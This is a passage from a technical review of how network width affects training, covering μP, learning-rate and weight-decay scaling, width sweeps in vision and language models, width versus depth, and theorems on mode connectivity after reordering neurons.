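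Two width sweeps from 2025 seem to disagree about what happens at large widths. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained networks of increasing width on small, fixed subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 runs per setting. They tracked the kernel's effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the network learns. The rank rose with width, then levelled off and fell slightly, which they attribute to the networks approaching the kernel regime. They put the largest width that still supports feature learning at less than a tenth the width of typical large language models.

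Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that feature learning can survive at much larger widths under the standard parameterisation. At width p, one training step with learning rate η changes the features of the middle layers by about η√p. If η shrinks like 1/p to keep the output stable, these changes shrink towards zero as the width grows. The squared loss requires a stable output because a large output produces a large error, which makes the next step even larger. The cross-entropy loss removes this requirement by first converting the outputs into probabilities, so the error signal is a probability minus a label and stays between −1 and 1 however large the outputs become.

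The learning rate can therefore fall as 1/√p rather than 1/p. At a width of 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.01, a step changes the middle layers' features by about 1 and the outputs by about 100, which does no harm. Haas and colleagues proved this for SGD over a fixed number of steps and tested it in fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide. In deep networks, the highest stable learning rates fell roughly as 1/√p under cross-entropy and as 1/p under the squared loss. Changes to the first layer's features still shrink toward zero as width grows.

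Both groups used cross-entropy, so the loss function does not explain their disagreement. Differences in learning rate may explain it, since Haas and colleagues tuned the rate at each width. The small datasets used by Nikolaou and colleagues may also matter, because a network can fit a few examples without moving its weights far. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes practical networks as often operating far from the kernel limit. In its account, the regime depends on initialization scale, learning rate and width together, so on this evidence no single width marks the start of the kernel regime.

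### Networks that learn features at every width

μP keeps feature learning equally strong at every width, so a sweep under μP does not mix the effect of width with a drift into the kernel regime. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, ran such sweeps on images and text. In the main experiments they showed the networks new data at almost every step, so the training loss also measured performance on unseen examples.

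| Data | Network | Training | Width at which the loss curve stops changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million small images | 18-layer residual network | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet, about a million photographs | 18-layer residual network | four passes, with heavy random alterations | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | four-layer transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |
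| C4, web pages | transformers, starting from a 125-million-parameter design | 2.5 billion tokens | none given; the curves agree early and separate later |

On CIFAR-5m, the loss curves of sufficiently wide networks nearly coincided for the whole run. On the harder tasks, networks of all large widths began on the same curve, but the narrower ones diverged from it first, with higher losses. A network therefore needs to be wider to follow the common curve when the task is harder or training is longer.

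Vyas and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs for the correct answer on individual test examples. As width grew, the outputs differed less from one width to the next and approached those of the widest network. To compare hidden layers, the researchers computed each layer's feature kernel, which records how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of inputs. The kernel's similarity to the widest network's, measured by CKA, rose towards 1 with width. The transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on the others, also converged.

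The agreement extended to noise in the loss, which jumped up and down at the same steps in networks of different widths when they were trained with a high learning rate, batches of 32 images and the same order of data. This would be expected if the networks all approximated a single infinite-width network. It also fits the mean-field prediction that a network wide enough to follow the limiting equations gains nothing from more neurons. Below that width, wider networks had a lower loss at the same step, which supports the conventional claim over a limited range of widths.

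### Why narrow networks fall behind

A narrow network could do worse simply because its random start matters more. Averaging the outputs of many networks of the same width removes that randomness. Vyas and colleagues therefore split the excess loss of a network of width N into two parts:

$$L_{\text{single}}(N) - L_{\infty} = \underbrace{L_{\text{single}}(N) - L_{\text{average}}(N)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{average}}(N) - L_{\infty}}_{\text{bias}}.$$

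Here L_average is the loss after averaging the outputs, and the widest network is used to approximate the infinitely wide one. Theory predicts that the variance between runs falls as 1/N. Averaging E independent networks also divides it by E. A network of width 512 and an average of four networks of width 128 should therefore both have a quarter of the variance of a single network of width 128. If variance were the only problem, the wide network and the average would do equally well.

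In the experiments, single wide networks beat averages of narrower ones. At small widths the bias was much larger than the variance, and it was larger still on harder tasks. Averaging a few networks was enough to show this, and on ImageNet, using more than three hardly lowered the loss further.

The bias also shrank more slowly or quickly than simple theory predicts, depending on the task. For ImageNet after two passes and Wikitext-103 after one, the training loss closely followed

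$$L(N) = C N^{-\beta} + D,$$

where C, D and β are fitted constants. A first-order correction to the infinite-width limit gives β = 1 for every task, but the fitted exponents differed between tasks and were far from 1. That correction may work early in training, before small differences in the kernel have had time to add up.

Vyas and colleagues traced the bias to the kernel's eigenvectors in a simple case, a network in the kernel regime learning a quadratic function. They averaged the kernels of many narrow networks and compared the average with the kernels of wide ones. The eigenvalues were almost the same, but more of the target function lay along slow eigenvectors in the narrow networks.

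The two-point kernel from earlier, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, shows how much this can matter. If a share s of the initial squared error lies along the slow eigenvector, the error at time t is

$$(1-s)\, e^{-3.2t} + s\, e^{-0.8t}.$$

At t = 5, the error is about 0.0018 when the slow share s is 0.1 and 0.0037 when it is 0.2. With the larger share, training takes another 0.87 units of time to reach the lower error. The kernels of the trained CIFAR-5m networks showed a similar but slight difference. In this account, extra width speeds up training by aligning the kernel better with the task, which is a different mechanism from the one in the NTK convergence proof.

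### What changes when the data repeat

The close agreement between widths weakens once networks see the same examples many times. Vyas and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m. Training losses kept changing with width up to the largest networks they could train, and neither the variance nor the bias in the training loss went to zero. These losses were close to zero and plotted on a logarithmic scale, so gaps that look large can be small in absolute terms. On test images, both variance and bias approached zero as width grew. In a separate ImageNet experiment with another convolutional network, the training curves of different widths stayed together for about five passes through the data and then separated sharply.

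The researchers gave half of their 50,000 training images wrong labels. Some averages of narrow networks then did better on test images than averages of wider ones. This failure of generalisation does not show that the wider networks were harder to train, because a network that fits wrong labels more closely can have a lower training loss but a worse test score.

Vyas and colleagues also limit their conclusion to a fixed training time. Large projects usually train wider networks for longer, which gives finite-width errors more time to accumulate, so the networks may never converge to a common curve.

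### What a width sweep can show about ease of training

The effect of width in a sweep can depend on the scaling rule. Vyas and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under two rules, set so that the networks behaved identically at width 128. Under the NTK parameterisation, wider networks learned more slowly because their features changed less. Under μP, wider networks learned slightly faster. The researchers also trained transformers of several widths under the standard parameterisation at one fixed learning rate. The loss of the widest transformers stayed flat because the rate was too high for them.

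Lowering the learning rate for the wide network creates a different problem, because each pass through the data then covers less training time. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026), a physics study that fits the internal structure of the proton to scattering data, compares a small network with hidden layers of 25 and 20 units to one with two layers of 500. The wide network's largest kernel eigenvalues were bigger, so it was trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ instead of the small network's 10⁻⁶. It had not converged after 20,000 passes. But its training time in gradient flow, which is approximately the learning rate times the number of passes, was only 0.002 by then. The small network reached that value after 2,000 passes.

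The study treats gradient-flow time as the fair basis for comparison, which is right for testing whether two networks follow the same path. If the aim is to limit the cost of computation, the number of steps matters instead, and each network should use its own best learning rate, which requires a search at every width. μP reduces this work because the best rate stabilizes as width grows, as *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows for linear networks.

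Each training step also takes more computation in a wider network. Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic in the matrices between them, so a wide network can need fewer steps and still use more computation overall. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) analyzes this trade-off in a simplified model whose effective learning rate adjusts during training. In some cases, widening raises that rate by more than it raises the computation required, and training reaches a given loss faster with about the same amount of compute. The gain per unit of compute peaks at a width below the dimension of the data. For other kinds of data, the narrowest model is the most efficient.

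Capacity is harder to separate from ease of training. A wider network can represent more functions, so its lower loss on ImageNet may mean that it learns faster, or that a narrow network could not reach that loss however long it trained. The teacher–student experiments avoid this ambiguity because a student as wide as its teacher can already fit it exactly. Extra neurons still made far more runs succeed in the simulations by Huang and colleagues. Early agreement between widths in the μP sweeps is also informative, because the narrow networks have not yet reached the limits of what they can represent by then.

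Most of these sweeps measure speed and provide little evidence about reliability. Measuring reliability requires counting failures over many random starts, which takes too much compute for large networks. Vyas and colleagues trained four transformers per width on Wikitext-103, and Aich and colleagues used the same single random seed at each width. Four runs would probably miss a failure that happens one time in twenty.

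The results of Haas and colleagues go against the conventional claim about learning-rate tolerance under the standard parameterisation. Their scaling rules imply that widening a deep network trained with SGD from 256 to 16,384 units lowers the highest stable learning rate about eightfold under cross-entropy and 64-fold under the squared loss.

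## Width in language-model training

Most language models are transformers trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A transformer's width is the length of the vector that represents each token, and most of its layers widen in proportion. A model's loss is usually given in nats, so a loss of 3 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%.

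### Fewer steps, but not always less computation

The best-known evidence on speed is from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), not counting those that store the vocabulary. Larger models reached a given loss in fewer steps and with fewer tokens. After an initial phase, the loss of a model with N parameters roughly followed

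$$L(N, S) = \left( \frac{6.5 \times 10^{13}}{N} \right)^{0.077} + \left( \frac{2100}{S} \right)^{0.76},$$

where S is the number of steps when each step uses a very large batch of text. A tenfold larger model needs about ten times as much arithmetic per token. The formula gives these values for two sizes:

| Target loss | Steps, 100 million parameters | Steps, 1 billion parameters | Computation used by the larger model |
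|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 17,800 | 3,700 | 2.1 times as much |
| 2.85 | 117,000 | 5,200 | less than half as much |
| 2.75 | never reaches it | 7,000 | – |

Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.2 times larger than the most economical size needs 45% fewer steps but 20% more computation.

The second term of the formula does not contain N, so in this fit the part of the loss that training removes shrinks at the same rate at every model size, and larger models reach a given loss sooner only because the loss they are approaching is lower. This is weak evidence that larger models are easier to optimise. They may approach a lower loss because they can represent more, although small models could also approach a higher loss partly because optimisation fails.

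The formula also uses the number of parameters rather than width. When Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters roughly fixed, a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) suggests that the advantage of size depends on how rare the material is. The researchers mixed extra tasks into the training text at different frequencies. On frequent tasks, larger models needed fewer examples but otherwise learned in much the same way as smaller ones. When a task appeared about once per batch, small models followed the larger ones at first and then levelled off at a higher loss. On these rare tasks, larger models also did better with the same total computation.

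*Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended μP to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, and tested width more directly. The researchers trained four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768, using the same base settings. The wider models matched or beat the narrower ones at almost every point in training. The exception was a brief period around 100 million tokens, which may be noise, since there was only one run per width. This is strong evidence that wider transformers train faster per step under μP. But the widest model is 128 times as wide as the narrowest, so the matrices between its hidden layers need about 16,000 times as much arithmetic per token.

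With a fixed amount of computation, there is a best width. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) kept the depth at 16 layers and trained wider models on fewer tokens, so that every model within a budget used the same computation. They fitted a U-shaped curve to the losses at each budget and took its minimum as the best size. Beyond that size, the harm from having fewer training tokens outweighs the benefit of extra width.

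### Why a learning rate can fail on a wider model

A learning rate that works for a narrow transformer can make a wide one diverge. The reason is easy to see with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. At learning rate η, most weights therefore move by about η per step, however small their gradients are.

A hidden unit multiplies p inputs of about size 1 by its weights and adds up the results. Under the standard parameterisation, the weights start at about size 1/√p with random signs, so the sum starts at about size 1. But on a given example, the weight updates all tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one step changes it by about ηp.

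| Width | Typical starting weight | Change in the sum at a rate of 0.001 | Rate under the 1/width rule | Change in the sum at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 1.0 | 0.00025 | 0.26 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 8.2 | 0.000031 | 0.26 |

At a width of 8,192, a step of 0.001 is less than a tenth of a typical weight, but the combined effect of such steps across all of a unit's incoming weights is much larger than the unit's original value. Dividing the learning rate by the width keeps this change constant as the network widens. SGD under μP doesn't need this correction for hidden weights because their gradients already shrink with width, but Adam cancels that shrinkage.

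Lowering the rate for the whole model creates another problem. The embeddings, which turn each token into a vector, do not add up p inputs, so their updates have the same effect at every width. At a width of 8,192, a rate 32 times lower would suit the hidden weights but make the embeddings learn 32 times more slowly. μP, whose derivation for SGD appears above, solves this by giving the layers different rates:

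| Weights | Starting size, standard | Starting size, μP | Adam rate, standard | Adam rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | same at every width | same at every width | η | η |
| Hidden | 1/√p | 1/√p | η | η/p |
| Output | 1/√p | 1/p | η | η/p |

In practice, p here is the width relative to that of the small model used for tuning.

*Tensor Programs V* reports that a transformer of width 8,192 under the standard parameterisation had a higher training loss than its counterpart under the maximal update parameterisation (μP), even when the standard model used its best single learning rate. In another experiment, widening standard models trained at a small fixed learning rate improved them only up to a width of about 2,048. At a large fixed rate, widening could make them steadily worse.

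### Tests of learning-rate transfer

Under μP, one can tune a narrow model and use its learning rate for a wide one. The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers tuned a model of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, which took 7% as much compute as training the large one. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The comparison is less clear because the rerun also used a different method of encoding word positions and less precise arithmetic.

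Newer tests mostly support the finding that the best learning rate transfers across widths, at least in small models. Lee, Biloki and colleagues tried widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 in four kinds of transformer. At the larger widths, the best rate from the smallest width gave a loss at most 0.8% above the best achieved. These models had only four layers, compared with 16 in the main study. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tuned a small fully connected network of width 48, then reused its settings in wider networks, either unchanged or scaled with μP. For networks trained from scratch, the unchanged settings did worse as width grew, while μP scaling stayed close to the best result from a dense search at each width.

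One explanation for learning-rate transfer involves sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. Gradient descent becomes unstable at a lower learning rate when sharpness is greater. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites an analysis in which sharpness stays nearly the same across widths under μP.

The 1/width rule does not suit every network. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) recommends dividing the hidden-layer learning rate by width to the power of 3/4 for transformers that keep their vectors at a fixed length. A model 16 times wider would need a rate 8 times lower, rather than 16 times lower. Changing the optimiser can remove the need for a correction. In *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026), an optimiser that normalises each row of an update had nearly the same best rate at different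 model sizes. The researchers tried six rates, each 2 or 2.5 times the one before, so they could have missed smaller shifts.

All of these tests concern where the best learning rate lies. Wide models would be less sensitive to the choice of learning rate only if the range of good rates also grew with width, and a stable optimum doesn't show that it does.

### Why the standard parameterisation often works anyway

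Many large models still use the standard parameterisation, with a single learning rate tuned at each size. The best rate falls more slowly with width than infinite-width theory predicts. Haas and colleagues explained much of this by showing that the cross-entropy loss tolerates very large outputs. For transformers trained with Adam, they found that the normalisation layers also affect the best rate. These layers rescale each token's vector and usually multiply each entry by a trainable factor. As with embeddings, the effect of updating these factors does not grow with width.

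Haas and colleagues trained transformers with widths up to 4,096. The best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√p with trainable factors and closer to 1/p without them, where p is the width. If the width increases 16-fold, the learning rate should therefore be lowered about fourfold with trainable factors and about 16-fold without them.

They also tested a competing explanation, that as training goes on, updates in wide networks stop pushing in the same direction. The change in the sum above would then grow like η√p instead of ηp, which would permit larger learning rates. But after about 2,000 batches, the alignment between updates and activations still depended little on width.

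A popular compromise combines the standard starting weights with μP's learning rates. Earlier experiments favoured this combination for transformers, but Haas and colleagues found that on image data, its best learning rate fell as networks got wider. They still recommend μP's learning rates over the standard parameterisation's single rate.

### Weight decay also has to change with width

μP controls the size of updates near the start of training, but language models train for far longer. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that learning-rate transfer works mainly in the early stages, and that extending it requires adjusting weight decay, a small pull of the weights towards zero at every step. In AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, a step is

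$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(\hat{G} + \lambda W),$$

where Ĝ is Adam's rescaled gradient and λ is the strength of the decay. If the updates were independent, they would add about η² to a weight's squared size s² at each step, and the decay would remove about 2ηλs². The two balance at s = √(η/2λ), whatever the starting weights were. The careful choice of starting weights in μP therefore stops mattering.

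Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, measured the consequences in transformers. Late in training, the largest factor by which a hidden matrix stretches a vector was roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\eta / \lambda}\; p^{0.75}.$$

If a model becomes 16 times wider, η falls 16-fold under μP. With λ unchanged, the square root shrinks by a factor of 4 and the power of p grows by a factor of 8, so the matrix stretches vectors twice as much. A normalisation layer after the matrix cancels this in the output but halves the gradient that passes back through the layer. The effective learning rate then depends on width again.

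Fan and colleagues therefore recommend increasing λ in proportion to √p, or fourfold in this example, which returns the stretching to its original level. They report that both the learning rate and the weight decay then transfer across widths. A rival rule increases λ in proportion to p to keep ηλ, the fraction of each weight removed per step, constant. In the example, this would instead halve the stretching. Both rules imply that keeping the weight decay fixed affects comparisons between widths.

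### Instabilities that grow with size

Some causes of failed runs become stronger with width. *Tensor Programs V* measured how much several quantities changed during the first four Adam steps. Under the standard parameterisation, the logits (the scores from which a model computes its output probabilities) and the attention scores (which determine how much one token draws on another) changed more in wider transformers. Under μP, neither change grew with width.

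An attention score is the inner product of two vectors of length d, usually divided by √d. For random vectors with entries of about size 1, the inner product is about √d, so the score is about 1. Training aligns the vectors, and the inner product can then approach d. Dividing by √d then gives a score of about √d, which is 8 for vectors of length 64 and 32 for vectors of length 1,024. Scores that large can make a token attend almost entirely to a single other token. μP divides by d instead. The problem does not grow if a model widens by adding attention heads with the same d.

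Large logits alone do not make training diverge under cross-entropy, but Haas and colleagues suggest that they may be why developers use the z-loss, which penalises large logits. Trainable normalisation layers also help, since they kept training stable at higher learning rates in the experiments above. Other precautions are warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and gradient clipping, which limits the size of a step. These precautions are so common that successful large runs provide little evidence of how often wide models would fail without them.

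*Tensor Programs V* reports translation experiments on a transformer with 211 million parameters. The researchers ran three independent searches, each trying three random settings on the full model, and two of the searches ended in divergence. Training also diverged with settings copied from a model a quarter as wide under the standard parameterisation. With μP, the same amount of computation allowed 64 trials on the narrow model, and the chosen settings worked on the full model in all three searches.

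μP doesn't prevent every failure. The 6.7-billion-parameter model diverged frequently because of numerical problems until the researchers switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. Numbers that grow with width can exceed the range of a low-precision format even when the learning rate is suitable.

These results show that widening a model without adjusting its settings can make it less reliable, but they don't show whether well-tuned wide models fail more or less often than well-tuned narrow ones.

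### Width compared with depth

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained transformers of 30 shapes and argued that language models should be wider and shallower. For the 18 smaller shapes, which all saw 6.4 billion tokens, the final losses were:

| Layers | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 | Width 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.332 | 3.945 | 3.542 | 3.558 |
| 4 | – | 3.793 | – | 3.398 |
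| 8 | 4.039 | 3.543 | 3.406 | 3.100 |
| 12 | – | 3.473 | – | 3.067 |
| 16 | 3.929 | 3.435 | 3.128 | 3.049 |
| 24 | – | 3.468 | – | – |
| 32 | – | 3.441 | – | – |

At a fixed depth, the wider model almost always had the lower loss. The exception was at two layers, where increasing the width from 1,024 to 1,536 increased the parameter count by 65% but raised the loss by 0.016. At width 512, adding layers lowered the loss up to a depth of 16. The loss was 0.033 higher at 24 layers than at 16, and at 32 layers it was almost the same as at 16.

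These small differences are hard to interpret because Fahim and Karim used one random seed for every shape. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their own losses varied by about 0.02 between seeds. Fahim and Karim also used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for every shape. A rate that suits a width of 512 is three times too high for 1,536 under the 1/width rule. An excessive rate could explain the two-layer exception, although the deeper models still improved at a width of 1,536.

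The 12 larger models give a better view of the trade-off, because they compare shapes with similar numbers of parameters. The widest shape was not the best at either of the two sizes with five shapes:

| Size | Widest shape | Best shape | Deepest shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 billion | 12 layers, width 2,560: 2.847 | 24 layers, width 1,792: 2.821 | 80 layers, width 1,024: 2.978 |
| about 3 billion | 16 layers, width 3,840: 2.553 | 40 layers, width 2,432: 2.519 | 72 layers, width 1,792: 2.681 |

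At about 7 billion parameters, there were only two shapes. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 reached a loss of 2.298, and one with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 reached 2.417. The deeper model had 7% fewer parameters, but by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, that accounts for only about 0.01 of the gap. Very deep and narrow shapes seem to be worse, but the gap is about 5%, close to the few per cent that Kaplan and colleagues found when they varied shape.

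If Fahim and Karim's explanation is right, width makes optimisation easier. They propose that gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers, so that the earliest layers of a deep model barely learn, and that gradients shrink more slowly in wider models. Their measurements show this slower shrinking, but the evidence linking it to the loss is weaker. At width 512, their fitted curve has gradients falling to 1/e of their size over about 32 layers, twice the depth at which the loss was lowest. They also advise using no more layers than about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width. This limit would be 19 to 21 layers for their three best large models, which have 24, 40 and 32.

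Most studies of model size vary width and depth together, so they cannot separate the two effects. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), for example, the models range from 3 layers of width 96 to 30 layers of width 1,504. Developers often change the learning rate, the batch size and the number of tokens as well. The four-layer experiment in *Tensor Programs V* varied only width, but it still does not separate ease of training from capacity, because no one knows how wide a transformer must be to fit natural text as well as possible.

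## What the theories predict about two independent runs

The convergence proofs concern whether the loss of a single run reaches zero. The same theories also describe the trained network, so they predict whether two runs from different random starts end up alike. The predictions differ between the kernel regime and the mean-field limit, and within each they depend on whether one compares outputs, representations, neurons or positions in the loss landscape.

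### Two runs in the kernel regime

An infinitely wide network in the kernel regime that trains to zero squared loss ends with the outputs

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} \big( y - f_0(X) \big),$$

where f₀(x) is the output before training and f₀(X) lists the starting outputs on the training inputs. The kernel values K and k(x) are the same in every run. If f₀ is zero everywhere, as with the paired neurons in Zhu's proof, the formula contains nothing random, and two runs agree on every input. At a finite width p their kernels differ by a sampling error of about 1/√p, and so do their outputs.

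With ordinary random starts, f₀ is a random function of about size 1 at every width. Write g for the difference between the two runs' starting outputs. The labels cancel, which leaves

$$f_A(x) - f_B(x) = g(x) - k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} g(X).$$

After training, the two runs' outputs do not differ on the training inputs. On other inputs, training removes only the part of their starting difference that the kernel can predict from that difference's values on the training inputs.

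The earlier example had two training inputs 49 degrees apart, with labels 1 and 0. Before training, two runs typically differ by about 1 on any input of length 1. After training, they agree exactly on the two training inputs. Halfway between them, where the average prediction is about 0.53, the runs typically differ by 0.14. On the input that points the opposite way, they still differ by about 1, as they did before training. These differences do not shrink as the network gets wider.

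The similarity between two inputs' hidden activations is an average over p random units. It barely changes during training and tends to the same limit in every run as width grows, so CKA between the hidden representations of two runs approaches 1. This also happens in untrained networks, so a high CKA score is not evidence that the runs learned the same thing.

Individual neurons match only as well as two random samples do. The p neurons of a layer can be treated as points in a space with d dimensions, one for each input. If the points fill a region of about size 1, each occupies a cell of side p^(−1/d), and the nearest neuron in the other network is typically about that far away. With 10 inputs and 10,000 neurons, this distance is about 0.4, ignoring constants. Training moves each neuron by only about 0.01, far too little to close the gap.

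### Two runs in the mean-field limit

In the mean-field limit, both runs start from the same distribution of neurons and follow the same equation, so after the same training time they have the same distribution ρ. Since the output is an average over ρ, they agree on every input, including inputs outside the training data. The random start has no effect in this limit because the starting output itself shrinks like 1/√p. The prediction also holds when training fails. In an example by Mei and colleagues, a poor starting scale left the network with a high error, and the theory predicts that every wide run from that starting distribution fails in the same way.

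The two runs' hidden layers also agree, because the similarity between two inputs' activations is another average over ρ. Unlike in the kernel regime, training changes this similarity.

The neurons of the two runs are independent draws from ρ, so how well they match depends on the shape of ρ. The XOR network is an easy case. Suppose training turns each unit of a very wide network into a copy of one of the two original hidden units, with equal probability, and the copies of each original unit split its output weight of 1 equally. Two such runs have identical outputs. But if their weights are averaged without reordering the units, about half of the pairs combine opposite units, whose hidden weights cancel. The output on (1, 0) and (0, 1) then falls from 1 to ½ and the loss is ⅛, however wide the network is.

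Reordering the units removes almost all of this barrier. At a width of 10,000, each run has about 5,000 copies of the first unit, and the two counts typically differ by about 56. So only 0.6% of the pairs remain mismatched after reordering, and the loss at the midpoint is about 0.00002.

Even the unordered average gives its two highest outputs to the right inputs. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so this may partly explain why Ito and colleagues could average very wide classifiers without matching neurons and lose little accuracy.

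### The conjecture that only the order of neurons differs

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that something similar holds for trained networks in general. They proposed that, for sufficiently wide networks, most solutions SGD finds belong to a set of networks whose neurons can be reordered so that no two networks have a barrier between them. This form of the conjecture requires one ordering per network that works with all the others at once, which is a stronger condition than having a suitable ordering for each pair separately.

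The restriction to solutions that SGD finds is necessary. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that for networks with activation functions such as leaky ReLU, the straight-line barrier between two exact solutions can be arbitrarily large and, under further assumptions, remains unbounded even after reordering the hidden units. For example, if we scale up the XOR network's hidden weights and scale down its output weights by the same factor, the error at the midpoint between the original and rescaled networks grows without limit as the factor increases.

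Entezari and colleagues argued that such lopsided solutions matter little in practice because SGD tends to balance the sizes of the weights in successive layers. SGD does not favour any particular order of the neurons, so they expected differences in order to account for most of the barriers between runs.

They proved a version of the conjecture for untrained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The hidden weights are uniform between −1/√d and 1/√d, the output weights are uniform between −1/√p and 1/√p, and the input has length √d. With high probability, some reordering of the second network makes the averaged network's output close to the average of the two outputs, with an error of order

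$$p^{-1/(2d+4)},$$

up to logarithms. The same holds at every other point on the line between the networks. This is enough to rule out a barrier for any convex loss that doesn't change too steeply, because the loss of an average of outputs is at most the average of the losses.

The bound shrinks extremely slowly with width. For 10 inputs the exponent is −1/24, so making the network a million times wider reduces the bound by only 44%.

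Entezari and colleagues thought that a more involved proof might extend the theorem to the kernel regime, but left this for future work. The extension is plausible for one hidden layer because the output weights in the theorem already have the size that NTK scaling gives them. Two neurons that start close together, with similar output weights, also receive similar updates, so a good pairing at the start should remain good after training.

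### Matching neurons as a transport problem

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024) obtained better rates and a theorem about trained networks in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*. They treat each layer as a set of points, one per neuron, with the neuron's incoming weights as coordinates. Reordering the second network's neurons pairs each point in the first network's layer with a point in the second's, and the best order minimises the average squared distance between paired points.

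Optimal transport studies how to move one pile of material onto another while minimizing a total that depends on how far each bit travels. A transport plan may split the material at one point among several destinations, which a permutation of neurons can't do. But when both piles consist of the same number of equal lumps, a theorem of Birkhoff implies that at least one optimal plan splits nothing. The total for the best reordering therefore equals the squared Wasserstein distance between the two clouds. Wasserstein distance is the standard measure of distance in this field.

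If p points are drawn independently from a bounded distribution in d ≥ 5 dimensions, their expected squared Wasserstein distance from that distribution is known to be at most of order p^(−2/d). If both networks' neurons come from the same distribution, both sets of neurons are close to it and therefore to each other. Matched neurons then have nearly the same activations, and so does the neuron halfway between them. Only the output layer still changes along the line, and it moves the output steadily from that of one network to that of the other.

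The remaining difficulty is that training makes the neurons dependent on each other. They start as independent random draws, but each is then updated using errors that all of them cause together. Ferbach and colleagues solve this for two-layer networks with a result from mean-field theory. When the network is wide and the learning rate is small, each neuron stays close to an imaginary neuron that starts at the same place but is updated using the limiting distribution ρ instead of the actual neurons in the network. These imaginary neurons are independent draws from ρ.

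The resulting theorem covers two networks trained separately with SGD for the same time, with starting weights drawn from the same distribution. Given any tolerance and failure probability, the networks must be wide enough, and the learning rate must be below a limit that depends on the width. Then, except with at most the chosen failure probability, some reordering of the neurons makes the output at every point on the line between the networks match the weighted average of their outputs, within the tolerance, for almost every input. The squared loss on the line therefore exceeds the weighted average of the networks' losses by at most a small amount. The theorem assumes bounded data, a smooth enough problem and a bounded activation function. The last condition excludes ReLU, although Ferbach and colleagues explain how to weaken it.

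Their proof also applies to more than two networks. If many networks come from the same distribution, one can match each to the same reference sample, and any two are then at most twice as far apart as each is from the reference. If the networks are wide enough, this gives each network the single ordering that the conjecture requires.

But the theorem gives little information about networks of practical width. The matching error shrinks only like p^(−1/s), where s must be greater than the dimension that the learned weights occupy. Without further information, we must assume that this dimension is d. The error from treating the neurons as independent shrinks like 1/√p, but it is multiplied by e^(K(1+T)³), where T is the training time and K is a constant. Even if K were 1, this factor would be about 6 × 10²⁷ at T = 3.

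### The widths that deeper networks need

For networks with several hidden layers, Ferbach and colleagues prove their result for random weights, and more generally for weights that satisfy an independence assumption within each layer. They do not prove that training preserves this independence in deep networks.

Extra layers cause a new problem. A neuron in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for each unit in the first, so the number of units in one layer is the dimension of the matching problem in the next. To reach an error of ε, the required widths grow as

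$$p_1 \sim \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}, \qquad p_2 \sim \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{p_1}, \qquad p_3 \sim \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{p_2},$$

and so on, up to constants and logarithms. With five inputs and ε = 0.1, the first layer needs about 100,000 units and the second about 10^100,000.

Making a layer wider than its minimum would further raise the width required of the next layer, but Ferbach and colleagues avoid this by approximating the wide layer with groups of identical neurons. The next layer then depends only on the sum of its weights from each group, so the dimension is the number of groups, not the full width. The theorem can therefore cover networks whose layers all have the same, very large width.

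They also show that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable for this kind of matching. Suppose the neurons of both networks are independent draws from a distribution that isn't concentrated on any lower-dimensional set, and the inputs vary in all d directions. After the best possible reordering, the expected squared difference between the weighted inputs of matched neurons, averaged over the layer, is still at least

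$$c \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{2/d}$$

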